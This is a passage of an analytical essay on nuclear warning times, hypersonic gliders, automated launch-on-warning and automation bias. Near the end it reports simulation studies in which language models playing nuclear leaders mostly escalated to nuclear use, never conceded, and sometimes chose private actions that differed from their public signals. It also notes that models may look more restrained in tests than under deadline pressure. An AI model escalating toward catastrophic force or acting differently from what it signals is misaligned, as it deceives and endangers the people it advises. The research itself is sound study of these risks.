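A hypersonic glider is launched on a large rocket, re-enters the atmosphere early and glides to its target without an engine. *Hypersonic Missiles*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, warns that such missiles leave a targeted state with "almost no time to respond". Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, tested such claims by simulating a glider and a ballistic warhead of the same mass on the same rocket. Their simulated glider was the HTV-2, an American experimental vehicle. Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, had estimated from test data that it generates 2.6 times as much lift as drag.

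In the simulation, the glider starts its glide about ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at 6.1 km a second. Drag slows it to about 4 km a second over the next 5,000 km, which takes another 16 or 17 minutes at an average speed of roughly 5 km a second. Tracy and Wright found that the glider arrives somewhat sooner than a warhead on the standard high path but well after one on a low path.

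O'Brien goes further and says that gliders are slower than traditional ICBMs over long distances, which would give leaders more time. According to Tracy and Wright's results, this is true only if the ICBM flies a low path. A glider arrives slightly sooner than an ICBM on the standard path, and each minute of difference reduces the seven to ten minutes that Blair's timeline leaves the president.

Defense News' *In support of US hypersonic system development* (2021) objects that the model covers only long-range gliders, a fraction of the weapons the Pentagon is developing. Breaking Defense (2021) points out that the HTV-2 last flew in 2011, and that Tracy and Wright accept that better designs would change their results significantly. But better designs could shorten the flight time only slightly. A glider that lost no speed would cover the same 5,000 km in just under 14 minutes, arriving only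 two or three minutes sooner.

### What radars lose when a missile flies low

Gliders do more damage to radar warning than to flight time. A ground radar cannot see past the horizon, so it detects a low object later than a high one. The distance at which an object at height h comes into view is

d = √(2R′h + h²)

where R′ is about 8,500 km, a third more than the Earth's radius, because air bends radar waves slightly downwards. A glider at a height of 40 km comes into view about 820 km away. At 5 km a second it covers that distance in under three minutes. A ballistic warhead at a height of 1,000 km comes into view about 4,200 km away and, at an average of 7 km a second, needs ten minutes to arrive. (The bending happens only in the lower air, so 4,200 km is somewhat generous. Without it the figure would be about 3,700 km.)

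RAND made a similar comparison in 2017 for missiles with a range of 3,000 km. According to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019), RAND found that a radar would detect a ballistic warhead about 12 minutes before impact and a glider about six. A glider would need to average only 2.3 km a second to cover 820 km in six minutes, so RAND probably assumed a slower or higher glider, as one would expect at shorter range. In both comparisons, the glider cuts the defender's radar warning time by at least half.

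The American radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain are well forward of most targets in the United States, so they can detect an ICBM in the middle of its flight. A glider passing directly over one of these radars would stay in view for about 1,640 km, or five and a half minutes. It could also fly around the radar, but the detour would reduce its range and speed.

Satellites can detect the large rocket that launches a glider as easily as any other ICBM-sized rocket. Tracy and Wright calculated that air friction then heats the glider's surface to well over 1,000 °C, so it keeps emitting infrared light. If a glider began its glide at 6 km a second, the Defense Support Program satellites of the 1970s could probably track it for the first 19 minutes, and newer satellites for nearly the whole glide. Once the glider became too faint for the newer satellites to detect, it could turn aside by at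 most about 200 km. In a later paper, Wright and Tracy found that a glider has to keep up its speed throughout the glide to evade missile defences, and higher speed also makes it hotter.

Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders are unlikely to meaningfully reduce the time for a response. This holds for a government willing to act on infrared data, but one that wants radar to confirm the attack would have much less time to respond. On Blair's timeline, the president's deadline for saving the silo missiles in a 27-minute attack is minute 17. A radar near the target would first detect the glider at about minute 24. The president would learn of the launch as early as with a ballistic missile, but would have to decide without radar confirmation.

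Better infrared tracking makes up for part of this. A satellite that follows a hot object for 15 minutes has much stronger evidence than one that has seen only a plume, because sunlight on a cloud can briefly look like a rocket plume but does not cross an ocean at 5 km a second. The evidence still comes from one kind of sensor, though, and a computer fault in the satellite network could corrupt the whole track.

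### Attacks on the warning system itself

Warning can also fail if an enemy damages the sensors and communication lines. Lowther and McGiffin fear that stealthy cruise missiles would arrive before the main attack and destroy important parts of the command system. If a missile destroyed the radar that would have confirmed an attack at minute ten, the president would not get that confirmation, even if the main attack took an hour to arrive.

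O'Brien expects such damage in a conventional war too. Nuclear and conventional forces share some satellites and networks, so an enemy may attack these without intending to start a nuclear war. War games offer some evidence that people would exploit such vulnerabilities. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which officers, officials and academics played out a tense crisis. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this advantage went on to launch a nuclear attack.

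Automation does not solve this problem, because software depends on the same sensors. Its designers would have to specify what it should do when the data stop. If it treats the loss of data as an attack, a power failure or a conventional strike on a satellite could start a nuclear war, but if it treats the loss as harmless, an enemy can disable the deterrent by disabling the sensors. The designers could have the software refer the question to a person, as the later proposal does when algorithms disagree, but this would use up some of the minutes that automation was supposed to save. Officers face the same dilemma, and NORAD was once prepared to read an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack, but officers can at least telephone the radar station.

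### What a machine could decide sooner

On Blair's timeline, people take 12 minutes to assess the warning, reach and brief the president, and send the order, plus seven to ten minutes for the decision itself. Software could in principle do all of this in seconds. Detection would still take about a minute and the launch seven, so an automated system would need about eight minutes in total. It could launch the silo missiles before a submarine missile arrived on an 11-minute flight, which no president could do, but it would be too slow against a missile on the low path, which takes six and a half minutes.

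To launch before the 11-minute missile arrived, the system would have to give the order by minute four, perhaps on infrared data alone. Garwin's proposal of the 1980s also accepted launching without confirmation from other sensors, although his missiles were to fly unarmed until they received a further command. In the earlier example of a crisis alarm, reports from two radars that detected nothing cut the probability of an attack from 91 per cent to about 2 per cent, but a machine that launched at once would have acted before receiving them.

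Requiring several algorithms to agree helps protect against errors in the algorithms. If three algorithms each misread one signal in a hundred, independently of one another, all three would misread the same signal once in a million. But they would all use data from the same sensor. In 1983 the Soviet satellite did detect glare where a missile plume would have been, and three programs might all have mistaken it for one. Lowther and McGiffin also cite dual phenomenology as a model of redundancy, but a system that has to act before radar data arrives cannot use it.

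Field also quotes Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, as saying that designers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another nuclear-armed country. Lowther and McGiffin reply that the present system already collects abundant data for training algorithms on separate tasks. Both points are fair, since software can learn to recognise a plume from the thousands of real rocket launches that satellites have recorded, but none of those recordings shows what distinguishes the start of a nuclear war.

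A Soviet computer program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their view of the United States as aggressive, and that its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983.

Lowther objects that critics expect perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress and defer to the group. He would put AI inside several layers of protection, as the armed forces do with people. A person is not automatically the safer choice, but the layers that stopped past false alarms included officers who spent several minutes comparing displays and telephoning one another. A system built to save those minutes would have to do without those checks.

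O'Brien sees a better use for automation earlier in a crisis. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a nuclear storage site on the Kola Peninsula, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Together the pictures were strong evidence that nuclear warheads had reached the island. Analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after American commanders had planned an invasion without knowing about the warheads. If software had matched the pictures in October, Kennedy would have had days to think about what they meant.

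### Submarines and the loss of leaders

The United States always has ballistic-missile submarines at sea, and destroying the silos would not affect them. Lowther and McGiffin do not discuss these submarines when considering whether to rely on surviving forces. O'Brien notes in passing that some would be at sea even if Poseidon attacked their bases. Horowitz made a broader point to Field, saying that a state with a secure ability to strike back "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed".

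Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. Those people would die under an automated system too, because missiles launched on warning cannot stop warheads already in flight. At best, the launched missiles destroy weapons the enemy has held back. Faster retaliation saves lives mainly if it deters the attack, and an enemy who expects retaliation from submarines already has a strong reason not to attack.

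Submarines that survive an attack still need someone to order them to launch. A missile on a low path could reach Washington from 2,000 km away in six and a half minutes, before the briefing Blair describes would have begun. The president might die without hearing of the attack, and the submarine crews might wait for an order that never came. If an enemy thought this likely, the submarines would deter it less than one would expect from their number. On this point, Lowther is reasonable to worry that both the peacetime network and its hardened backup would fail.

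O'Brien's remedies are mobile command posts, spare communication links, a president's aircraft that can refuel in the air, and letters of last resort. British prime ministers write these letters for submarine commanders to open only if an attack has destroyed the government. All of these remedies allow a response after the attack, so nobody has to decide while the warheads are in flight. The same is true of a backup like Perimeter, which acts only after explosions. These arrangements still have risks, since a sealed letter may not suit the circumstances and a commander who loses contact may wrongly conclude that the government has been destroyed. But the commander has hours or days to find out. The threat to leaders is therefore a good reason to build command systems that can survive an attack, but a poor reason to launch on warning.

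The case for launching quickly would be stronger if submarines became easy to find. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, raises the possibility that AI could make the oceans transparent. If an enemy could track every submarine, the United States would depend much more on its silos and bombers. Mobile land-based missiles would also become more attractive, and they would give a president more time than an automatic launch from a silo would.

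#### Russia and smaller nuclear powers

According to the introduction to the same interview, the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. This is plausible because geography probably gives Russian leaders less warning than American ones, and few of Russia's missiles might survive a first strike. A Russian planner could have better reason than an American one to accept all of Lowther and McGiffin's premises.

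Automatic launch on warning would still be unsafe for Russia. With so little radar warning, a machine would have to act on very little evidence, and a Russian satellite system has mistaken sunlight for missiles before. A system like Perimeter guards against the loss of leaders with much less risk from a false alarm, and mobile launchers and submarines address the loss of missiles more directly.

States with small arsenals may feel the pressure most. In 2017 RAND's *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles* warned that the spread of these missiles to other countries would make strategic war more likely. According to FlightGlobal, RAND expected that countries with limited strategic forces might set them up to launch on warning. Such countries also usually have fewer sensors. If the United States automated launch decisions, they could copy its system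 and argue that a responsible government had found it necessary.

If a rival copied the system, the country that automated first would also be in more danger. Suppose each country's system would launch by mistake once in 500 years on average. Either mistake would start a war, because the other system would detect the missiles and fire back, so a mistaken war would begin about once in 250 years. Neither government could reduce the risk below once in 500 years by improving its own software.

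### Automated threats as a commitment

Apart from speed, a machine might deter better than a person because its threats would be more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be ruinous for both sides. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to two drivers heading straight at each other, where the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer could work the same way, because the computer would not reconsider when it was time to launch.

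Even if the other side is unsure that the threat is real, it should give way if p × L is greater than V, where p is the chance that its opponent will use nuclear weapons, L is the harm this would do and V is the harm of giving way. If a government thinks a nuclear strike would be ten times as bad as giving way, it should give way when the chance of a strike is above 10 per cent.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes such threats more believable. In three experiments, British respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version they read, Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. In the second, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. When the threat was human-controlled, Russia's president kept the decision to launch. When it was automated,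 an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO's action. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public, about 400 for each version of the explicit threat. Automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and the estimated chance of accidental nuclear use by more than 13 points. With automation, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the Russian red line, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control.

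In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to cross the red line.

The third experiment, in October 2024, put all three versions to 117 members of the British Parliament. Their average answers were:

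| | Vague warning | Human-controlled threat | Automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the red line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The members of Parliament found the automated threat no more believable than the human-controlled one, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. The difference on the seven-point scale was only 0.18, with a p-value of about 0.04. The test appears to have been one-sided, and a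 two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Schwartz and Horowitz's later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), calls the effects "meaningful but modest" and advises NATO countries against automating their own launch decisions. It also discusses a problem that the experiments set aside, which is that in a real crisis the target could not be sure the system was on. A state would be unlikely to show its rivals the code, in case they found a weakness, and it would have good reason to bluff, since falsely claiming to have automated could bring the advantages without the danger.

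The results give Lowther and McGiffin only indirect support. The experiments concern a state that threatens to use nuclear weapons first to protect a conquest, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. A threat to retaliate for such an attack is already much easier to believe, so automation would add less to its credibility.

A president who could turn on the automatic mode in a crisis could presumably also turn it off, and an adversary might count on that. Removing the off switch would make the threat more convincing, but then nobody could stop the system if it responded to a false alarm.

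## What software advice does to a decision made in minutes

As far as outsiders know, the United States has not built the automatic system that Lowther and McGiffin described. Its armed forces are buying software that sorts sensor data, scores warnings and helps staff plan, but most of it has no declared connection to nuclear launch decisions.

### What the armed forces are buying

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI software to identify missile and space threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the software would combine radar data, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence, and issue alerts with a confidence score. The DIU wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. An analyst could check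 each alert, a person could supervise the system and step in, or the alert could go straight into an automated process. Peck describes a tool for missile defence and does not mention nuclear launch decisions. But missile defence and nuclear warning share some satellites and radars, so the Pentagon could later use similar software for both.

DIU has also requested software to connect the Space Force's separate ground systems. DIU considers slow manual coordination a weakness because rivals are using AI to "compress decision timelines". This software has no stated nuclear role either.

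US Strategic Command also uses AI. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help staff analyse large streams of data, according to Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander did not name a particular task in the quoted statement, which could refer to the command's extensive routine planning and analysis. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Their example of progress was cybersecurity for the nuclear command network, which does not involve advice on whether to launch.

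The software closest to nuclear warning removes false missile tracks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a machine-learning program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to work out whether the object is likely to be a missile. Such a filter does not recommend a response, but it affects what officers see. If it wrongly discarded a real missile's track, they might never see it.

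Other software tries to predict launches before they happen. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a product from Rhombus Power made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 78 per cent were accurate. Few if any of these can have concerned a nuclear attack, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the software would predict one. Its predictions could still affect how officers interpret a warning. NORAD's old rule counted strategic intelligence alongside satellites and radars, so a mistaken prediction and one faulty sensor would have justified a high-confidence assessment of attack.

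### What the software could improve

Software can compare reports from many sensors faster than officers can telephone one another. On 3 June 1980, a program that compared the displays with the sensor data could have flagged the mismatch within seconds, whereas NORAD took about three minutes to report it. Such a program can also fail, as NORAD's first one did three days later. Agahi adds that software could recognise unusual readings from a failing sensor, or compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Fewer false tracks would also give officers more time for the reports that matter.

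Faster assessment could give the president more time. In Blair's timeline, the warning teams take three minutes to assess an attack. If software cut this to 30 seconds, the president could start deliberating at minute 7.5 instead of minute 10, and would have nine and a half minutes instead of seven before the deadline for saving the silo missiles.

Faster data processing would give the president more time to think but no more evidence by the deadline, because the radars would not report any sooner. It also would not help staff find a president who is travelling or asleep.

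### Who would get the saved minutes

Time saved by software might not give the president longer to decide, because other parts of the chain could use it first. The air force reportedly once added several minutes to its launch procedure just to keep the missile crews synchronized. Planners might find a similarly practical use for two minutes saved by software.

In conventional war, American commanders have used such software to strike faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the army's use of the Maven Smart System, which helps staff identify targets. With 20 people, one army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped American forces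 attack thousands of targets in a short time.

Speed is worth less in a nuclear decision because the arrival of the enemy's warheads sets the deadline. In Blair's timeline, an order at minute 12 saves no more silo missiles than an order at minute 17. But Blair also reports that staff already press the president for a quick answer. They might start pressing earlier if a confident assessment arrived earlier. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, fears that faster processing will encourage a faster pace of operations and weaken human oversight of both the key decisions and the plans behind them.

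Competition could also use up the time that the software saves. DIU justifies its request partly by what rivals are doing, and those rivals can justify their own software in the same way. Unless the procedures reserve the saved minutes for deliberation, the president may have no more time than before and receive a recommendation presented with more confidence.

### How a recommendation can become the decision

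Someone with the authority to reject a recommendation may still find it hard to do so. In the manual mode of Lowther and McGiffin's later proposal, the president would need a reason to depart from the response on the screen and would have only minutes to find one while officers waited for an order.

Fear of blame could favour either launching or not launching. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for equally harmful action. This should discourage launching, which is an action. But once software has recommended a launch and the war room has begun to prepare the order, agreeing may feel like inaction, and refusing like an action that needs defending. The effect is likely to be strongest when the system will launch unless someone objects.

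Officers further down the chain have similar worries about overruling the software. If they pass on a false alarm that it rated as genuine, they have followed procedure, but if they dismiss a real attack, they have wrongly overruled it. Even Petrov, who correctly judged an alarm to be false, received a reprimand over his paperwork.

Skill may fade as well. After a few years with the new software, an officer who used to compare raw data from several sensors may only know how to read the software's score. Very reliable software could make this worse by giving people few reasons to check it. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

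Even an officer who wants to check the software's advice may have nothing to check it against until radar data arrives, perhaps only two minutes before the deadline.

Trust in automation contributed to the deaths of three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after the system classified the aircraft as incoming missiles. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the losses partly to faults in the automated tracking and in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, and partly to human mistakes and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews had reason to trust the system, because the missiles it was built to stop left them little time to react. Short reaction time is also the usual argument for automation in nuclear warning.

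Rejecting correct advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Training officers to distrust software would therefore not solve the problem. They need to know when it is likely to be wrong, and they can learn little about that from experience if the software has never had to recognise a real attack.

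### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow advice on a simple military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, each person had ten attempts to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Part of the aircraft was hidden, and they had seven or ten seconds for each attempt.

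In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could keep or change their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing and training.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. The chance of changing after advice from an algorithm was 19 per cent for those least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those moderately familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. People also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, where less of the aircraft was visible.

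Changing an answer is not always a sign of automation bias, because the advice may be right. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, people correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, little better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow software described as thoroughly tested. People with perfect practice scores changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every practice aircraft wrong.

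Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets changed their answers less often, but the article gives two sets of figures. The rates are 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians in its summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text.

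The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when Kahn and colleagues described it as thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The civilians switched about equally often in both cases. To isolate automation bias, Kahn and colleagues examined the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer in a guide. Civilians followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of those rounds.

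Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may have made the cadets better at judging when to trust the software, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, and the earlier survey had shown that skilled people switch less. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, though Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little for recognising aircraft.

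If skill explains much of the difference, the result is less reassuring for nuclear warning. The cadets had five practice rounds in which they immediately learned whether they were right. Warning officers can practise in exercises, but none has had such feedback from a real nuclear attack.

No lives depended on the answers in these experiments, either, and it is hard to say how people would answer if the stakes were higher. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose, but the Patriot crews trusted theirs when lives were at risk. Neither experiment tested senior officials, who would have to judge a recommendation to launch as well as a report of an attack.

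Some software designs reduce automation bias. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective ones make people question the output and verify it independently. That takes time, so a system designed this way would save the president less time.

### Why software has trouble learning to recognise an attack

A learned classifier is a program that labels new cases using patterns found in labelled examples. Designers would have to train it on simulated attacks, so a good test result would mainly show that its labels matched their assumptions about what an attack looks like.

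In November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. A classifier trained on similar simulations would probably have identified it as a real attack with high confidence.

Testing can set only a rough upper limit on a classifier's error rate. If a classifier labels 10,000 recorded launches without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. NORAD held 3,294 routine conferences on missile reports in 1983. With that many reports, a classifier that erred three times in 10,000 would mislabel about one a year, even if new launches resembled the recorded ones.

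Years of faultless service would not show that the software could recognize a real attack either. NORAD held 17,796 routine conferences between 1977 and 1983, and none concerned a real attack on the United States. A program that always answered "no attack" would have had a perfect record over those years, even though it could never detect one.

The confidence score can mislead in another way, because it partly reflects the mix of examples in the training data. Suppose half of the examples are simulated attacks and the classifier gives a new report a score of 99 per cent. If only one report in 100,000 comes from a real attack, the chance that this one does is about 0.1 per cent, by Bayes' rule. Engineers can correct the score if they know what share of reports come from real attacks, but nobody knows that share, and it changes in a crisis. An officer who sees "99 per cent" on a screen may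 not know what share the score assumes.

A classifier can also fail in conditions missing from its training data. With enough examples of sunlight glinting off high clouds, one at Serpukhov-15 in 1983 might have learned to reject the false signals. But the satellites were new and had recorded few such examples. Without them, a bright spot near where a missile plume should appear would have resembled a launch more than anything else the classifier had learned, and could have received a very high score. Petrov doubted the alarm partly for reasons that were not in the sensor data.

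Engineers can design software to refer unfamiliar data to a person. This would help with unusual sunlight or a new kind of research rocket, but a real attack might look unfamiliar too, especially if the enemy avoided the patterns in the simulations. People would still have to judge the difficult cases, and they would have less practice because the software handled the easy ones.

An enemy may also try to deceive the software. Peck reports that existing tools have trouble distinguishing objects that are close together, a weakness an attacker could exploit with decoys. Someone who knew which speeds, shapes and altitudes a filter discards could try to make a missile resemble a harmless object, and a hacker could insert false tracks. People are also easy to deceive, but officers at different command posts may notice different things, while every copy of a program makes the same mistake when it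 receives the same data.

Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than working out whether it is a threat, because judging the threat requires knowledge of the political and military situation. A program that received only the radar data from Thule in October 1960 could not have taken into account that Khrushchev was in New York.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can process written intelligence and news reports as well as sensor data. They could supply some of the missing political context, but that raises the question of what they would recommend. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

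In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, and simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. The scenario set a time limit in twelve of the 21 games.

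At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

Each percentage in this table is the share of games in which a model reached a given level, including by accident. The wins exclude games that a model played against itself.

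| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threat of strategic strikes | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. Without a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model. With one, it reached tactical nuclear use in every game and won three-quarters of them. Its opponents had often come to predict restraint, and their forecasts missed the change.

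GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. In one game, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign one turn before the time limit and described the strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets. The simulation's accident rule then turned this into all-out war. In another game, it chose a final nuclear warning, and a similar accident followed. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

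Payne thinks GPT-5.2's usual restraint may come from training in which people rewarded less aggressive answers, but he cannot confirm this from outside the company. If he is right, tests without a deadline could make a model look much safer than it would be in a crisis.

Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Some of the deadline games also involved regime survival or fear of a first strike, either of which could encourage escalation by itself.

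The deadlines were also set in turns, not minutes. The models could write a full assessment before every move, and wrote about 780,000 words in total, so the games do not show what happens when someone has too little time to think. They show how the models played when a loss was about to become final, which resembles the choice over silo missiles.

Other features of the games limit how far their results apply to real command systems. The countries were fictional, and the rules rewarded winning. People did not play the same games for comparison, so the rules may partly explain the high rate of nuclear use. The models also did not have to judge whether a satellite report was false. The accidents were the closest test of this, because the other side had to respond to a move that nobody had intended.

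Earlier studies had similar findings. Payne cites Rivera and colleagues (2024), who found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios. He also cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

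Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but a staff officer might ask one to summarise a crisis or compare possible responses. The officer would probably mention that warheads were due to land within minutes, and Payne's results suggest that this detail could make the advice more aggressive. A president who saw only the summary could not tell whether this had happened.

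## Ways to lengthen decision time and keep people in control

A president with hours to decide could have staff check a warning, or a computer program's advice about it, against radar, intelligence reports and telephone calls. In Blair's timeline of a Russian attack, the president has seven to ten minutes. The missiles arrive in 27 to 30 minutes, and the other tasks, from detecting the attack to launching the last silo missile, take 20. A government could try to speed up those tasks, but it can gain far more time by making it safe to decide after it is too late to save the silo missiles.

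| Measure | What it changes in the time budget |
|---|---|
| De-alerting | Launching takes hours or days, so no order can save the silo missiles |
| Delayed response | The president gives an order within minutes, but the forces act on it hours later |
| Retiring silo missiles | The president has no missiles to "use or lose" |
| Better-protected leaders and communications | The order can go out after the first explosions |
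| More sensors | Detection takes less than its present one minute |
| Preparation and practice | Less of the briefing goes on basic explanation |
| Sharing warning data | Officers assess a warning faster or with better evidence |

### De-alerting

A state can de-alert a missile, for example by storing its warhead elsewhere. This raises the launch time in the decision window formula from seven minutes to hours or days. The window for saving the silo missiles falls below zero, so the president gains nothing by hurrying. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, explains that the delay has to last longer than the incoming missiles' flight, so that leaders can learn whether the warning was real by seeing whether there are explosions.

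India has promoted the idea at the United Nations through a resolution that dates from 1998, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). There is also a partial precedent from 1991, when Washington and Moscow took thousands of warheads off alert and American bombers stood down from 15-minute readiness. Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, gives this little weight because most of the missiles taken off alert were no longer needed and both sides kept a strong force ready to launch.

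Opponents of taking missiles off alert fear a race to re-alert. In a crisis, each government would want to ready its missiles first, because it could then attack while the other side's were still unusable. Each would therefore have reason to start early, which would look like preparation for an attack. Ford compares this with 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on moving before Russia had finished mobilising. The Obama administration considered lowering the alert rate of its ICBMs in 2010 and decided against it on these grounds. Chambers and colleagues endorsed that decision in their 2019 study for Congress, adding that crews who no longer trained for a quick launch would lose proficiency and might make mistakes when they put the missiles back on alert.

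The danger of a head start in re-arming depends on what the first missiles can destroy. Suppose two countries each have 400 silo missiles with their warheads in storage, and each can re-arm 20 a day. One starts three days early and has 60 missiles ready before the other has any. If each missile carries one warhead with a 70 per cent chance of destroying a silo, the 60 missiles would destroy about 42 of the other country's silos. If each carries ten such warheads, they would destroy about 322. The attacker might do better by aiming at the warhead depots, which are fewer and easier to destroy than silos.

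The attack would not destroy submarines at sea in any of these cases. If a country de-alerts its silo missiles but keeps submarines on patrol, a rival would gain little by winning the race to re-alert. Ford notes that even Blair, a leading advocate of de-alerting, warned of "breakneck re-alerting" in a crisis and thought that forces already on alert could help steady it. The objection is much stronger against plans to take every weapon off alert, especially if submarines had to return to port to collect their warheads.

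An agreement that covered only silo missiles would appeal less to Russia, which relies heavily on land-based missiles. It would also be awkward to verify. Ford points out that if each side can clearly see the other's de-alerting, it will also notice the first step towards reversing it, and may start returning its own missiles to alert sooner. If it cannot see this, it will suspect cheating and have reason to secretly keep some of its own missiles ready.

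Chambers and colleagues conclude that de-alerting would bring "inordinate risk" in present conditions, though they think a joint measure with Russia might be worth pursuing. The model by Barrett and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much such a measure would help if both countries reversed it in every crisis. When the model allowed mistaken launches only in crises, the median risk fell from 0.009 a year to 0.003. De-alerting in calm periods could therefore remove about two-thirds of the estimated risk, if the race to re-alert did not make crises more dangerous.

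### An order that takes effect hours later

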